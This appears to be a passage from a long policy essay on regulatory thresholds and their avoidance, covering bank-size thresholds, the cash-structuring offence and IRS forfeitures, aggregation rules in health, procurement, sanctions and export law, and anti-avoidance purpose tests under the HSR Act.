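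The evidence does not seem to show that the thresholds work as a progressive tax on bank size. Morgan and Yang accept that a $10 billion bank is no danger to the financial system, and they found no evidence either way at $50 billion or $250 billion. A bank's costs also rise sharply when it grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion, then rise little until the next threshold, which encourages it to cross with a big merger. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation of the Dodd-Frank rules, banks with $10 billion to $50 billion lost a little market share and banks above $50 billion gained some. The gain was only 0.02%, but a tax on size should have reduced the larger banks' share.

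### Thresholds that tighten on their own

A bank can cross a dollar threshold without growing relative to the economy. If total spending in the economy grows 5% a year, a $6 billion bank that grows at the same rate will pass $10 billion in less than 11 years. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that unchanged thresholds add to the compliance burden even when a bank's relative size and risk stay the same, EconoTimes reported. She said some thresholds had not changed in four decades.

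The obvious solution is to index the thresholds, as regulators already do elsewhere. For 2027, they raised the exemption threshold for consumer credit transactions from $73,400 to $76,300. Choosing an index is harder. With inflation of 2.5% and growth of 5% in nominal GDP, which rises with both prices and output, a $10 billion threshold would reach about $12.8 billion after ten years if it followed prices and $16.3 billion if it followed GDP. GDP makes more sense if the aim is to cover banks that are large relative to the economy. If the aim is to protect customers, it's less clear why the threshold should rise faster than prices, since a bank with $12.8 billion would have about as much business, after inflation, as one with $10 billion had ten years earlier.

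Bowman has argued for indexing the thresholds to nominal GDP, according to Banking Dive. Banks also hoped for an index tied to economic growth, Bautzer (2026) reported in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*. The capital proposals that regulators issued in March 2026 would tie the extra capital charge on the largest banks to nominal GDP, but various other thresholds to consumer prices (Federal Reserve, 2026).

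The wider update has moved slowly. In June, Bowman told lawmakers that the Fed was revising its thresholds to reflect growth and inflation (Roland, 2026, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*). In October, she said the Fed planned to raise the size at which tougher standards begin (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). By 1 December, the Fed was still developing the proposal, which would adjust the thresholds every five years.

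That proposal covers only regulations that belong to the Fed alone. Congress set the $10 billion thresholds for the debit cap and the consumer bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act, so Congress would have to change them. Two House Republicans, French Hill and Andy Barr, have proposed a package that would index asset thresholds to nominal GDP.

Indexing a threshold to inflation raises it but doesn't reduce the jump in regulatory burden for banks that cross it. Adjusting it every five years could even give banks a new reason to delay growth. With annual inflation of 2.5%, a $10 billion threshold would rise to about $11.3 billion at the first adjustment, so a bank with $9.9 billion in assets a year earlier would do well to wait until then to grow.

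## Structuring cash: when splitting is itself the offence

A customer who keeps her cash deposits at $9,900 to avoid a report can go to prison for up to five years, even if she earned all the money honestly. By contrast, a bank can legally hold its assets at $9.9 billion to put off the Dodd-Frank duties. Some other laws also depend on a person's reasons for staying below a threshold, but usually the only consequence is that the duty applies anyway.

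### What the bank has to add up

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 gave the Treasury power to require reports of cash transactions from both banks and their customers, but the Treasury put the duty on the banks alone. A customer can still keep the bank from having to file a report by splitting the cash into smaller transactions.

One easy way to avoid a report was to make several deposits on the same day, and in 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule to stop it. The current version, *Aggregation* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), counts all of a bank's US branches as one bank. The bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and come to more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so someone who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day doesn't trigger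 a report.

The words "has knowledge" cause most of the difficulty. When three deposits of $4,000 go into the shopkeeper's own account, the bank's computer can add them up. That is harder when one man deposits $4,000 into each of three other people's accounts, because a bank that never asked his name may not know that he deposited all $12,000. Of the banks GAO interviewed, some record who makes every cash transaction, one large bank starts at $500, and three other large banks don't collect this information below $10,000.

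FindLaw's *Aggregation* reproduces the casino rule, under which a casino's knowledge includes what its own books, logs and computer files show. FinCEN also considered a money-transfer company whose customer gave cash to two of its agents on the same day, including $7,000 to the second. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN replied that an institution must file a report if it knows of transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day.

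A bank may also have reason to add up the cash of companies with the same owner. FinCEN (2012) discussed an earlier ruling about someone who owned three companies, each with its own tax number and account, and regularly used money from one to pay the others' expenses. Sharing money this way makes the companies look like one business.

### The 1986 offence

The daily total doesn't catch a customer who comes back the next day. Congress had already dealt with this in 1986 by making structuring a crime. Before then, prosecutors had to use other laws. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes an earlier case in which a man bought about 21 cashier's checks for $185,200, some under false names. He argued that he couldn't be guilty of concealment because he had no duty to report his cash. An appeals court rejected the argument in 1983, although he was right that the duty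 to report was the bank's.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone, "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", to cause a bank to omit a required report or file a false one. It also forbids structuring a transaction for that purpose, helping someone else do so, or attempting it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year, according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

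The government must prove that the customer structured her transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report.

A customer who stays below $10,000 can still be the subject of a suspicious activity report. Congress authorised the Treasury to require these reports in 1992, and banks must generally file one when they spot a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. They can add linked transactions together to reach that figure, and they must not tell the customer about the report. Transactions that appear arranged to avoid a cash report count as suspicious. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 cases of structuring in suspicious activity reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

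### Three ways to deposit $12,000

Suppose the shopkeeper makes three deposits of $4,000. If she makes them all on Monday, even at three branches, the bank should add them up and file a cash report for $12,000. Splitting the cash has not avoided the report, but she may still have committed a crime, because the offence includes attempts. Investigators call this "imperfect structuring". *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found such same-day reports in 87 of the 235 case files with usable documents. The customers generally did not know that the bank had filed them. The bank would file the same report if the shopkeeper went to three branches because she runs three market stalls, but in that case she would have done nothing wrong.

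If a shopkeeper deposits $4,000 in cash on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday to avoid a cash report, no day's total passes $10,000 and the bank has no such report to file. She has still committed the full offence of structuring. The bank may send a suspicious activity report, but three deposits of $4,000 from a shop are not very suspicious.

Finally, suppose the shop takes in $4,000 a day and she deposits it every evening. She is innocent, but the bank's records are identical to those in the second case. The bank doesn't see her till records, which would show that she had only $4,000 by Monday, rather than the full $12,000 she had in the second case.

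### Must she know it is illegal?

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks had to report large cash payments too, so he bought $9,500 checks from different banks. When he and his wife tried to buy two at once and a bank said it would have to file a report, they cancelled.

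The judge told the jury that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew about the banks' reporting duty and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1994 by five votes to four.

The majority's argument rested mostly on the word "willfully". The section on structuring already required a purpose of evading the report, while a separate section set out the punishment for anyone "willfully violating" the Act. If that purpose were enough for a conviction, "willfully" would add nothing. Appeals courts had also read the word as requiring a purpose to disobey the law when they applied it to other duties in the Act. The majority therefore concluded that Ratzlaf could be convicted only if he knew his structuring was unlawful.

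The government replied that nobody structures cash innocently. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, gave several counterexamples. A business owner might deposit $9,500 in cash twice a week, instead of more than $10,000 once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She also cited a nineteenth-century tax of two cents on any check for $20 or more. Someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 checks avoided the tax, and the Court had said in 1873 that this was legal.

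The dissenters had a good answer to the argument about "willfully". They thought the earlier cases had required only knowledge of the reporting duty. For the Act's other duties, the defendant is usually the person who had to file the report, so if he knows about the duty and ignores it, he also knows he is breaking the law. With structuring, the duty is the bank's, so a customer can know about it without knowing that avoiding the report is a crime. Ten of the eleven appeals courts that had considered structuring agreed with the dissenters.

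The dissenters also warned that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority thought juries could infer from a defendant's behaviour that he knew the law. A jury could probably have done so with Ratzlaf, who cancelled purchases as soon as a bank mentioned a report, though his behaviour is almost as consistent with only wanting privacy.

Congress reversed the result later in 1994 by giving structuring its own penalty clause, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and omits the word "willfully". The government no longer has to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal. Ginsburg had used the business owner with two deposits of $9,500 as an example of harmless behaviour. The government's lawyer had accepted in court that, unless the business owner had a special exemption, she could be prosecuted on the government's reading, which is now the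 law.

In 1988, the Treasury proposed making banks tell cash customers about the offence, but it withdrew the proposal the following year.

### Motives that count and motives that don't

Having obtained the cash lawfully is no defence, because the offence depends on why the customer kept the deposits small. Some reasons that sound equally innocent lead to opposite results.

One way to tell whether a customer split a deposit to evade a report is to ask whether she would still split it if banks stopped filing cash reports. A customer who makes two trips because she is afraid to carry $12,000 down the street would still make two, so she isn't trying to evade a report. A customer who makes two trips because she thinks a dishonest official might pass the reports to burglars would go back to one. She is trying to evade the report, and her fear of burglars only explains why. Courts haven't laid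 down this test, but it follows the third thing the government has to prove.

Suppose a shop's insurance covers only $10,000 in cash. The owner takes in $3,500 a day and deposits $7,000 every second evening, because a third day's takings would put her over the insured limit. Even if she knows all about cash reports, she is innocent of structuring, because she would make the same deposits if the reports didn't exist.

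Suppose she then has a very good Saturday and ends up with $14,000. If she cares only about the insurance, she can make two trips that day, and the bank will add up the deposits and report $14,000. If she makes the second trip on Monday, she has to explain the wait. The bank closing at noon could explain it, for example, but the insurance policy alone doesn't.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed 229 interviews with owners whose money the government had targeted and found reasonable explanations in 54. Some of these owners cited insurance limits. TIGTA could confirm that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of the 54 cases.

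In another 30 interviews, TIGTA described as reasonable the explanations of owners who wanted to avoid bank fees, worried about their safety, or disliked the time and "hassle" of the forms. The first two explanations are reasonable, but the third looks more like an admission, because a customer who stays below $10,000 to avoid the form is evading the report, even if she only wants to save time.

### Taking the money without a conviction

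Most owners whom investigators suspected of structuring never faced a trial. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, took their money through civil forfeiture, in which the government brings a case against the property instead of its owner. A judge issues a seizure warrant if there is probable cause to think that someone structured the money. To keep the money, the government must then show that structuring is more likely than not, but it doesn't need a conviction. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the IRS seized $130.6 million this way in 649 structuring investigations.

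TIGTA took a random sample of investigations from the first three of those years. It could identify the source of the money in 278. In 252 of these, or 91%, it found no evidence of an illegal source or any illegal activity other than structuring, and 210 of the 252 involved businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS had established tax offences in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case.

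These owners may still have been guilty of structuring. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner both knew that cash transactions above $10,000 triggered a reporting form and admitted keeping transactions below that amount, which comes close to proving the offence. In 39 interviews, the owner wanted to keep the transactions from the government, and some said they hoped to avoid an audit. Auditors found signs of an ordinary tax examination in only five of the 301 cases they reviewed, so the finding of "no evidence" of unpaid tax partly reflects how rarely anyone had checked.

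The seizure procedure seems hard to defend. Agents carried out 210 of the 229 interviews after seizing the money, often without telling the owner about the seizure until the end. They told only five owners about their rights, such as the right to stay silent. Judges approved the seizures based on a pattern of small deposits that an innocent shop can easily produce, without hearing the reason for it. In 37 cases, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of the settlement.

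The results were also uneven. A car dealership denied structuring and said it routinely deposited less than $10,000. The government seized about $262,000 and returned none of it. In a case from the same IRS field office, there was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid an audit. The government seized $500,000 from him and returned $450,000. Only one owner in the sample of lawful-money cases took her case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed its complaint late.

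Money may have influenced which cases agents chose. Police forces that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds, and state and local agencies received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million that the government had kept by September 2015. TIGTA doesn't show that this drove the choice of cases. It also points to a simpler reason, that some prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures because they could settle them fast and move on.

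The IRS replied, correctly, that it had followed the law. Its head of criminal investigation wrote that the Act doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). The agency had already changed its policy in October 2014 to stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. From June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

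Congress made the main limit on these seizures permanent in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or someone structured it to hide a violation of another criminal law. If the owner asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds, normally within 30 days, probable cause to believe that one of those conditions holds.

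The Act limits only seizures by the IRS and leaves the offence unchanged. A prosecutor can still charge a shopkeeper with structuring cash she earned lawfully, as happened in nine of the lawful-money cases in TIGTA's sample. An owner who structures cash to hide unpaid tax can still have it seized, because tax evasion is a separate crime.

### Are the reports worth it?

Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025. GAO found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's online portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed from fiscal year 2014 to 2023. GAO's *Money Laundering* had already argued in 1994 that the volume of reports could and should be cut.

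The 5.4% figure is rough. It leaves out reports whose main details an investigator reads in a list of search results without opening them, and reports that agencies read on their own computer systems. But it includes every downloaded report, even though someone can download 5,000 at once and read none of them.

A low rate of use doesn't prove that collecting the reports is wasteful, because investigators treat them as a searchable database and nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. GAO estimated that 96% of the agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and 91% considered them important. About 47% searched them as a standard part of every investigation.

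However, an estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said these would have been about as efficient. The criminal branch of the IRS, one of the few agencies that counts such cases, traced about 35 a year to cash reports. Institutions were filing around 18 million reports a year at the time, or about half a million for each case. The case count leaves out investigations already under way that a report helped.

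Police officials argue more convincingly that the threshold works even when nobody reads the reports, because criminals change their behaviour to stay below it and the odd behaviour gets them noticed. Someone with $500,000 in drug money needs at least 50 deposits to stay at or below $10,000 each time. If the Treasury had raised the threshold with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and seven deposits would be enough. Fifty deposits are easier to spot than seven, although a $70,000 cash deposit should also make a teller suspicious.

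A threshold of $72,880 would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Doubling the $10,000 threshold to $20,000 would have cut them by 65% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis cited in an earlier GAO study. At either level, the shopkeeper with $12,000 would have no report to avoid, so splitting her deposit would not be an offence. Much of the injustice in the lawful-money cases arose because structuring was a serious crime and the threshold was low enough for ordinary shops to reach every week.

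The Treasury's 2026 idea of setting a higher reporting threshold for longer-standing customers is meant to reduce the burden on community banks, PYMNTS reported. Established shops would benefit, which might give launderers a reason to use them. The change could also make structuring harder to prove, because a customer can't intend to evade a report without some idea of when the bank has to file it, and she might not know which threshold applied to her.

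Banks can already exempt some regular business customers from reporting, but they rarely do. Large banks told GAO that exemptions take more time and carry more risk than filing the reports. Many small banks said few of their business customers qualify.

### The border orders

While Congress and the Treasury discussed raising the threshold, the government lowered it for some businesses near the Mexican border. The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury impose extra reporting duties in a particular area for a limited time. In March 2025, FinCEN used this power to order money services businesses, such as check cashers and money-transfer shops, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. FinCEN said it issued the order because drug cartels used these businesses. In September 2025, it replaced the order with one that covered cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

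A threshold of $200 makes splitting almost pointless. Someone with $12,000 would need 60 separate transactions to stay at or below it, compared with two under the ordinary rule and about a dozen at $1,000. But it also subjects nearly everyone to reporting. A worker who cashes a $600 paycheck has to give her details for a government report, and a small shop has to file one for much of its daily business. If investigators already leave most reports unopened, it's not obvious what they would do with the extra ones. Raising the threshold to $1,000 reduced that burden, but a two-week paycheck could still trigger a report.

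The offence of structuring covers these orders as well as the $10,000 rule. Someone who cashes two $900 checks on different days to stay below an order's $1,000 threshold could face the same five-year maximum as Ratzlaf did. It's less clear whether she commits the offence if she takes a single $1,800 check to a shop one street outside the area the order covers. She has avoided the report on purpose, but she hasn't split anything, and the shop had no report to file.

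## Aggregation rules: deciding what counts as one

An aggregation rule adds related items together before anyone compares the total with the threshold, regardless of why the items were kept apart. A bank adding up a customer's cash for the day doesn't need to know why she made three deposits instead of one. The government does have to prove her intent to convict her of structuring.

### Why every threshold rewards splitting

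Suppose a set of duties costs a firm $1 million a year once it has more than 50 employees. The owner of a 90-person firm can divide it into two companies of 45, and neither will have those duties. Running two companies costs her an extra $0.3 million a year for separate accounts, leases and managers, so she saves $0.7 million a year.

Larger firms can do the same with more companies. If each extra company costs $0.3 million, splitting into four adds $0.9 million, which is still less than the duties cost. Four companies of 50 can employ 200 people, so every firm with 51 to 200 employees would save money by splitting, and the duties would in effect begin at 201.

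Now suppose the law counts all companies under common control as one employer. The two companies of 45 count as 90, so the owner pays both the $1 million and the $0.3 million. She would do better to keep the business as one company. She could still escape by selling one company to a stranger, but she would lose its profits.

This problem doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Let C(s) be the yearly cost of the duties to a firm of size s. Splitting the firm into parts of size a and b saves:

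C(a + b) − C(a) − C(b)

If firms below the threshold T pay nothing, any firm with a size between T and 2T can split into parts of size a and b, both below T, and save its entire cost, C(a + b). Firms of every size gain nothing from splitting or merging only if C(a + b) always equals C(a) + C(b), which requires a cost proportional to size. At $10,000 per employee, the 90-person firm pays $900,000, and so do its two halves together. A flat fee per firm would give small firms a reason to merge, because they would pay it once instead of twice.

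A proportional duty begins with the first employee, so it exempts no firm. Lawmakers who want to exempt small firms therefore need a rule about what counts as one firm, even if the cost rises gradually above the threshold. If the duty cost $25,000 for each employee above 50, a 90-person firm would owe $1 million, but two companies of 45 would owe nothing.

Although Japanese groups divided to save tax, French firms apparently didn't, so real firms may find it harder to divide than this example suggests.

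### Which companies belong together

The Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law of 2010, can penalise an employer with an average of 50 or more full-time employees if it doesn't offer them health insurance. To stop owners from splitting a business to stay below 50, Congress borrowed a test of common control from the tax code's pension rules. A parent company and a subsidiary count as one employer if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary.

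Two companies without a parent count as one if the same five or fewer people together own at least 80% of each company and their overlapping ownership is more than 50%. The overlap is the sum of each person's smaller stake in the two companies. Suppose Ann owns 60% of a bakery and 40% of a garage, and Bob owns the rest of both. Their smaller stakes are 40% each, so the overlap is 80% and the two companies are one employer. If Ann instead owned 90% of the bakery and 20% of the garage, the smaller stakes would be 20% for her and 10% for Bob. The overlap would be only 30%, so the companies would count separately.

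The aggregation rule applies regardless of why Ann and Bob have two companies, even if they opened the garage twenty years before the Act existed. The group's total determines only whether the duty applies, and the tax authority works out any penalty for each company separately.

Employment law has a looser test. The Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives workers unpaid leave, covers private employers that have 50 or more employees for at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year. Under the Labor Department's regulations, separate companies can count as one "integrated employer" depending on whether they share managers, mix their operations, run their staffing centrally and have the same owners, with no single factor being decisive.

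In Kaplow's terms, the tax test is a rule and the employment test is a standard. The tax test does not combine two companies if an owner holds 100% of one and 79% of the other, unless they work together closely enough to fall under a separate provision for service businesses. If she ran both from one office, she would find it much harder to avoid having them counted as one under the employment test. But an honest owner with two businesses may not learn whether the employment test combines them until an employee sues. AI laws that count a developer's affiliates have to choose between similar tests.

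### Which contracts, and over how long

Public bodies in the EU must advertise a contract across the Union and follow set procedures if its estimated value reaches a threshold. For 2026 and 2027, the threshold is €5,404,000 for building works (Cuatrecasas, *New EU public contract thresholds 2026–2027*, 2025). For supplies and services, it is €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for most other public bodies. An official who wanted to give work to a friend without competition could split the contract into pieces below these amounts.

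The aggregation rules are in Article 5 (*Methods for calculating the estimated value of procurement*) of the EU's 2014 procurement directive. A buyer who divides a project into lots has to add the lots together, and if the total reaches the threshold, the directive's procedures apply to each lot. A city also has to add its departments' purchases together, unless a department is independently responsible for its own buying.

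Suppose a town builds a school for €6 million, with €4.3 million for the main building, €0.9 million for the electrics and €0.8 million for the grounds. No lot reaches the €5,404,000 threshold, but the total does. The directive still lets a buyer award works lots below €1 million without the procedures, as long as those lots make up no more than 20% of the total. The limit here is €1.2 million, so the town can award either the electrics or the grounds this way, but not both.

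Article 5 also bans dividing a purchase so that it falls outside the directive, "unless justified by objective reasons", and bans choosing a valuation method with the intention of avoiding the directive. The directive therefore combines adding up values with a rule about motives, which is needed because officials can describe one purchase as several unrelated ones.

Banning lots would hurt small builders who can't take on a whole school, though it would be simpler. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's three main procurement directives with one regulation, the law firm Jones Day reported. Buyers would have to consider dividing contracts into smaller lots to help small firms take part, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Because the lots' values are added together, a town can divide a contract without gaining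 an exemption from the procedures.

The period counted matters as much as the list of contracts. Suppose the town pays €6,000 a month for cleaning. If the contract is open-ended, Article 5 requires the town to multiply the monthly price by 48, which gives €288,000, above the €216,000 threshold. If the town signs a new one-year contract for the same cleaning every January, it counts only twelve months, or €72,000.

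A town that chose yearly contracts to get the lower figure could be accused of subdividing, but one that wanted the chance to replace its cleaners every year would have a decent objective reason. Using a single period for both kinds of contract would remove the problem, though it would also treat a one-year commitment as if it were a four-year one. Drafters of AI laws that count training compute face a similar choice about whether to add up successive training runs.

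### Adding up owners

Sanctions law adds up shares in a company instead of staff or euros. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose property it has frozen, or "blocked". Americans generally may not deal with them. Without a further rule, a blocked businessman could trade through companies that aren't on the list and register a new one whenever OFAC found the previous one.

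In February 2008, OFAC announced that any company in which a blocked person owns 50% or more is blocked too, as the law firm White & Case explains. This 50 Percent Rule had an obvious loophole, because OFAC looked at each owner separately. If two blocked partners each owned 49% of a company, it could still trade, although blocked people owned 98% of it.

OFAC closed the loophole on 13 August 2014, when it began adding together the stakes of all blocked owners, held directly or indirectly (*Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*, 2014). In questions and answers published the same day, OFAC (2014) gives the example of a company in which two blocked people own 25% each. The company is blocked, even if OFAC sanctioned the two owners under different programmes for unrelated reasons.

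When a blocked person holds a stake in a business through another company, OFAC counts the whole stake if blocked people own at least half of that other company, and none of it otherwise. The counted stake can therefore be far from the blocked person's real share of the business.

| What the blocked person owns | Real share of the company | Is the company blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% directly | 50% | Yes |
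| Half of a holding company that owns half of it | 25% | Yes |
| 49% directly, and 49% of a holding company that owns the other 51% | About 74% | No |

The last owner holds 49% directly and 49% of the other 51% indirectly, but only the direct 49% counts. OFAC could still list the company by name, and it warns Americans in its guidance to be careful with companies in which blocked people hold a large minority stake or have control by other means.

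### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a separate list, the Entity List, of foreign companies and other bodies it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Sending them American goods or technology generally requires a license, and BIS refuses many applications.

For years, BIS applied the restrictions only to the listed company itself and any branch in the same country that wasn't a separate legal entity. A separately registered subsidiary could buy unless BIS listed it too. Even a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was generally outside the restrictions. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could set up new firms to get around the list. BIS then had to find each one and publish another rule to add it.

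The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, copied OFAC's approach by extending restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50% or more. BIS gives the example of Company C, in which listed Company A owns 35% and listed Company B owns 15%. Their stakes total 50%, so C is restricted. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, although A and B together indirectly own only 25% of it.

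BIS not only added owners' stakes together but also applied the strictest owner's terms. In the example, BIS would normally refuse licenses for sales to A but judge sales to B case by case. C, owned 35% by A and 15% by B, gets A's terms, and would get them even if the stakes were reversed.

BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China matched this by extending its own suspension of trade restrictions on certain US companies for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the American extension as part of the truce.

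For now the old test applies, and a separately registered subsidiary of a listed company can again buy without a license if nothing else restricts it. We can learn little from the suspension about whether the Affiliates Rule would work. BIS said it extended the suspension without considering public comments on the rule, and six weeks was too short to see how listed companies would rearrange their shareholdings. Companies that began rearranging them now have a reason to wait and see what happens in January.

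### Strangers who share an owner

An aggregation rule can impose duties on businesses that have almost nothing to do with each other. If one investor owns a bakery and a garage with 30 full-time employees each, the health-insurance duty applies to both because the group has 60. It doesn't apply to a rival bakery with 30 employees and a different owner.

Whether this is unfair depends on the reason for the threshold. If lawmakers set it at 50 because a small employer can't afford to administer a health plan, adding the two businesses together makes some sense, since the investor can run one plan for both. Adding makes less sense when the threshold is based on danger. Two small stores of explosives in different cities can't cause one large explosion, so a safety rule would work better if it counted everything stored on one site, whoever owns it.

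The Affiliates Rule raises a harder version of the problem. The people who own the other half of Company C may have no connection to A or B, yet they lose access to American technology because of who the other shareholders are. BIS allowed C to ask for an exclusion, and a temporary license covered some joint ventures with partners from the US or allied countries. But the committee that decides on exclusions must vote unanimously to grant one, while it needs only a majority to add a company to the list.

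### Who has to find out

A town knows which contracts it has signed and an owner knows which companies she has, but an exporter applying the Affiliates Rule has to find out who owns its customer, who owns those owners, and so on. BIS conceded that this could be difficult, especially when a company on a restricted-party list is privately held and publishes little about its holdings. The government's combined screening list, where exporters can look up names, would no longer name every company the restrictions cover.

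Exporters would also be liable if they unknowingly misjudged a customer's ownership. If they knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but couldn't find out how much, they would have to resolve the question, get a license or find an exception. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*, a law firm's summary, called the duty to investigate customers' ownership "eye-popping".

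BIS anticipated this objection, saying that exporters should already be doing these checks for OFAC's 50 Percent Rule and that private firms sell the data. This is a fairly good answer for a large exporter. Once it has traced a customer's owners, comparing them with a second list takes little extra work. But the answer doesn't help when nobody outside the customer's company knows who owns it.

BIS expected the rule to bring in about 260 extra license applications a year. It would also require a far larger number of checks on customers who turn out to be fine, which that figure leaves out.

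Under US cash-reporting law, by contrast, a bank has to add up only the transactions it knows are linked, so the government bears the risk that the bank doesn't know. This protects honest tellers but gives banks little reason to ask who is at the counter. Strict liability gives sellers a reason to ask, though BIS softened it slightly by considering the seller's knowledge when it sets the penalty.

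### The new line

Every aggregation rule has its own threshold or definition, and people can structure around that too. An owner can hold 79% of her second company. A listed company can cut its stake in a subsidiary from 50% to 49%. The Affiliates Rule applies only to foreign companies, so it doesn't cover a listed company's U.S. subsidiary.

The usual reply is that the new line is harder to stay under. Splitting a firm on paper costs a filing fee and some accounting, while getting below 50% ownership means giving someone else at least half of the profits and perhaps the power to replace the managers. If the new owner is a real investor, the listed company has given up something, and the investor may have its own reasons not to pass American chips along.

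This reply is weaker when the buyer is a cousin or an employee who holds the shares as a favour. It also doesn't work for the owner with 74% in the table, who gave up only about a quarter of the business. BIS asked for comments on whether the line should be lower than 50%. A 25% line would catch more of these arrangements, but it would also restrict more companies with mostly innocent owners and require exporters to trace smaller stakes.

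A BIS rule on advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. One part of it requires licenses for chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to certain companies, including any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This test doesn't use ownership percentages. A Chinese group can't avoid it by adding another subsidiary in Singapore, because the exporter looks at the ultimate parent. The group would have to move its headquarters or give up control. The test is harder to apply to a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a Singaporean one, since it may not be obvious which of them, if either, is the parent.

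## Purpose tests, powers to designate, and redrawn measures

An owner who keeps only 79% of her second company escapes the ownership test in the US health-insurance law, and the next aggregation rule will miss some other arrangement. Lawmakers have other tools for cases that aggregation rules miss. A purpose test disregards or punishes an arrangement made to avoid a threshold. A designation power lets a regulator impose the same duties on a particular firm below the threshold. Lawmakers can also change what a threshold measures after seeing how people avoid it.

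### Mergers arranged to avoid a filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department of large mergers and wait while officials check whether the deal would harm competition. In 2025, a deal generally had to be worth more than $126.4 million to require notice.

Suppose the threshold is $50 million and a company sells its twenty hardware stores to a rival for $60 million. The two sign five $12 million contracts, each covering four stores, and complete them on five successive days. Under the ordinary counting rules, no contract reaches the threshold. The FTC (2010) uses this example to explain Rule 801.90, which disregards any device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and applies the Act to the substance of the deal. Because the deal is in substance one $60 million purchase, the companies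 must file.

The agencies have to show that the parties chose the structure to avoid or delay a filing and that the real deal required one. FTC staff judge purpose by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. This resembles asking whether a bank customer would still split her cash transactions if banks filed no reports.

In March 2016, Toshiba was in financial trouble and wanted to sell its medical-equipment business to Canon before Toshiba's financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time to file and wait for clearance. Toshiba sold the voting shares to a newly created holding company for $900, and Canon paid about $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to acquire the voting shares. Neither sale was reportable by itself. Canon exercised the options in December, after filing and receiving clearance.

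Toshiba wanted the money by the end of March, which is an ordinary business reason, but the FTC staff didn't accept it as a defence because Toshiba got the money that early only by skipping the waiting period. The staff would have accepted a tax saving unrelated to the filing. Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each, together less than a tenth of one percent of the purchase price, which seems a small penalty for a nine-month head start.

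The agencies have rarely used the rule. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes investors in the 1980s who had an investment bank buy shares in a target company under an agreement that the investors would take over the shares later. Each investor's own holding stayed below the threshold, then $15 million. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent and settled three such cases in April 1988, including one in which Donald Trump agreed to pay $750,000. Because these cases and Canon's all ended in settlements, they leave unclear how much evidence of purpose a court would require.

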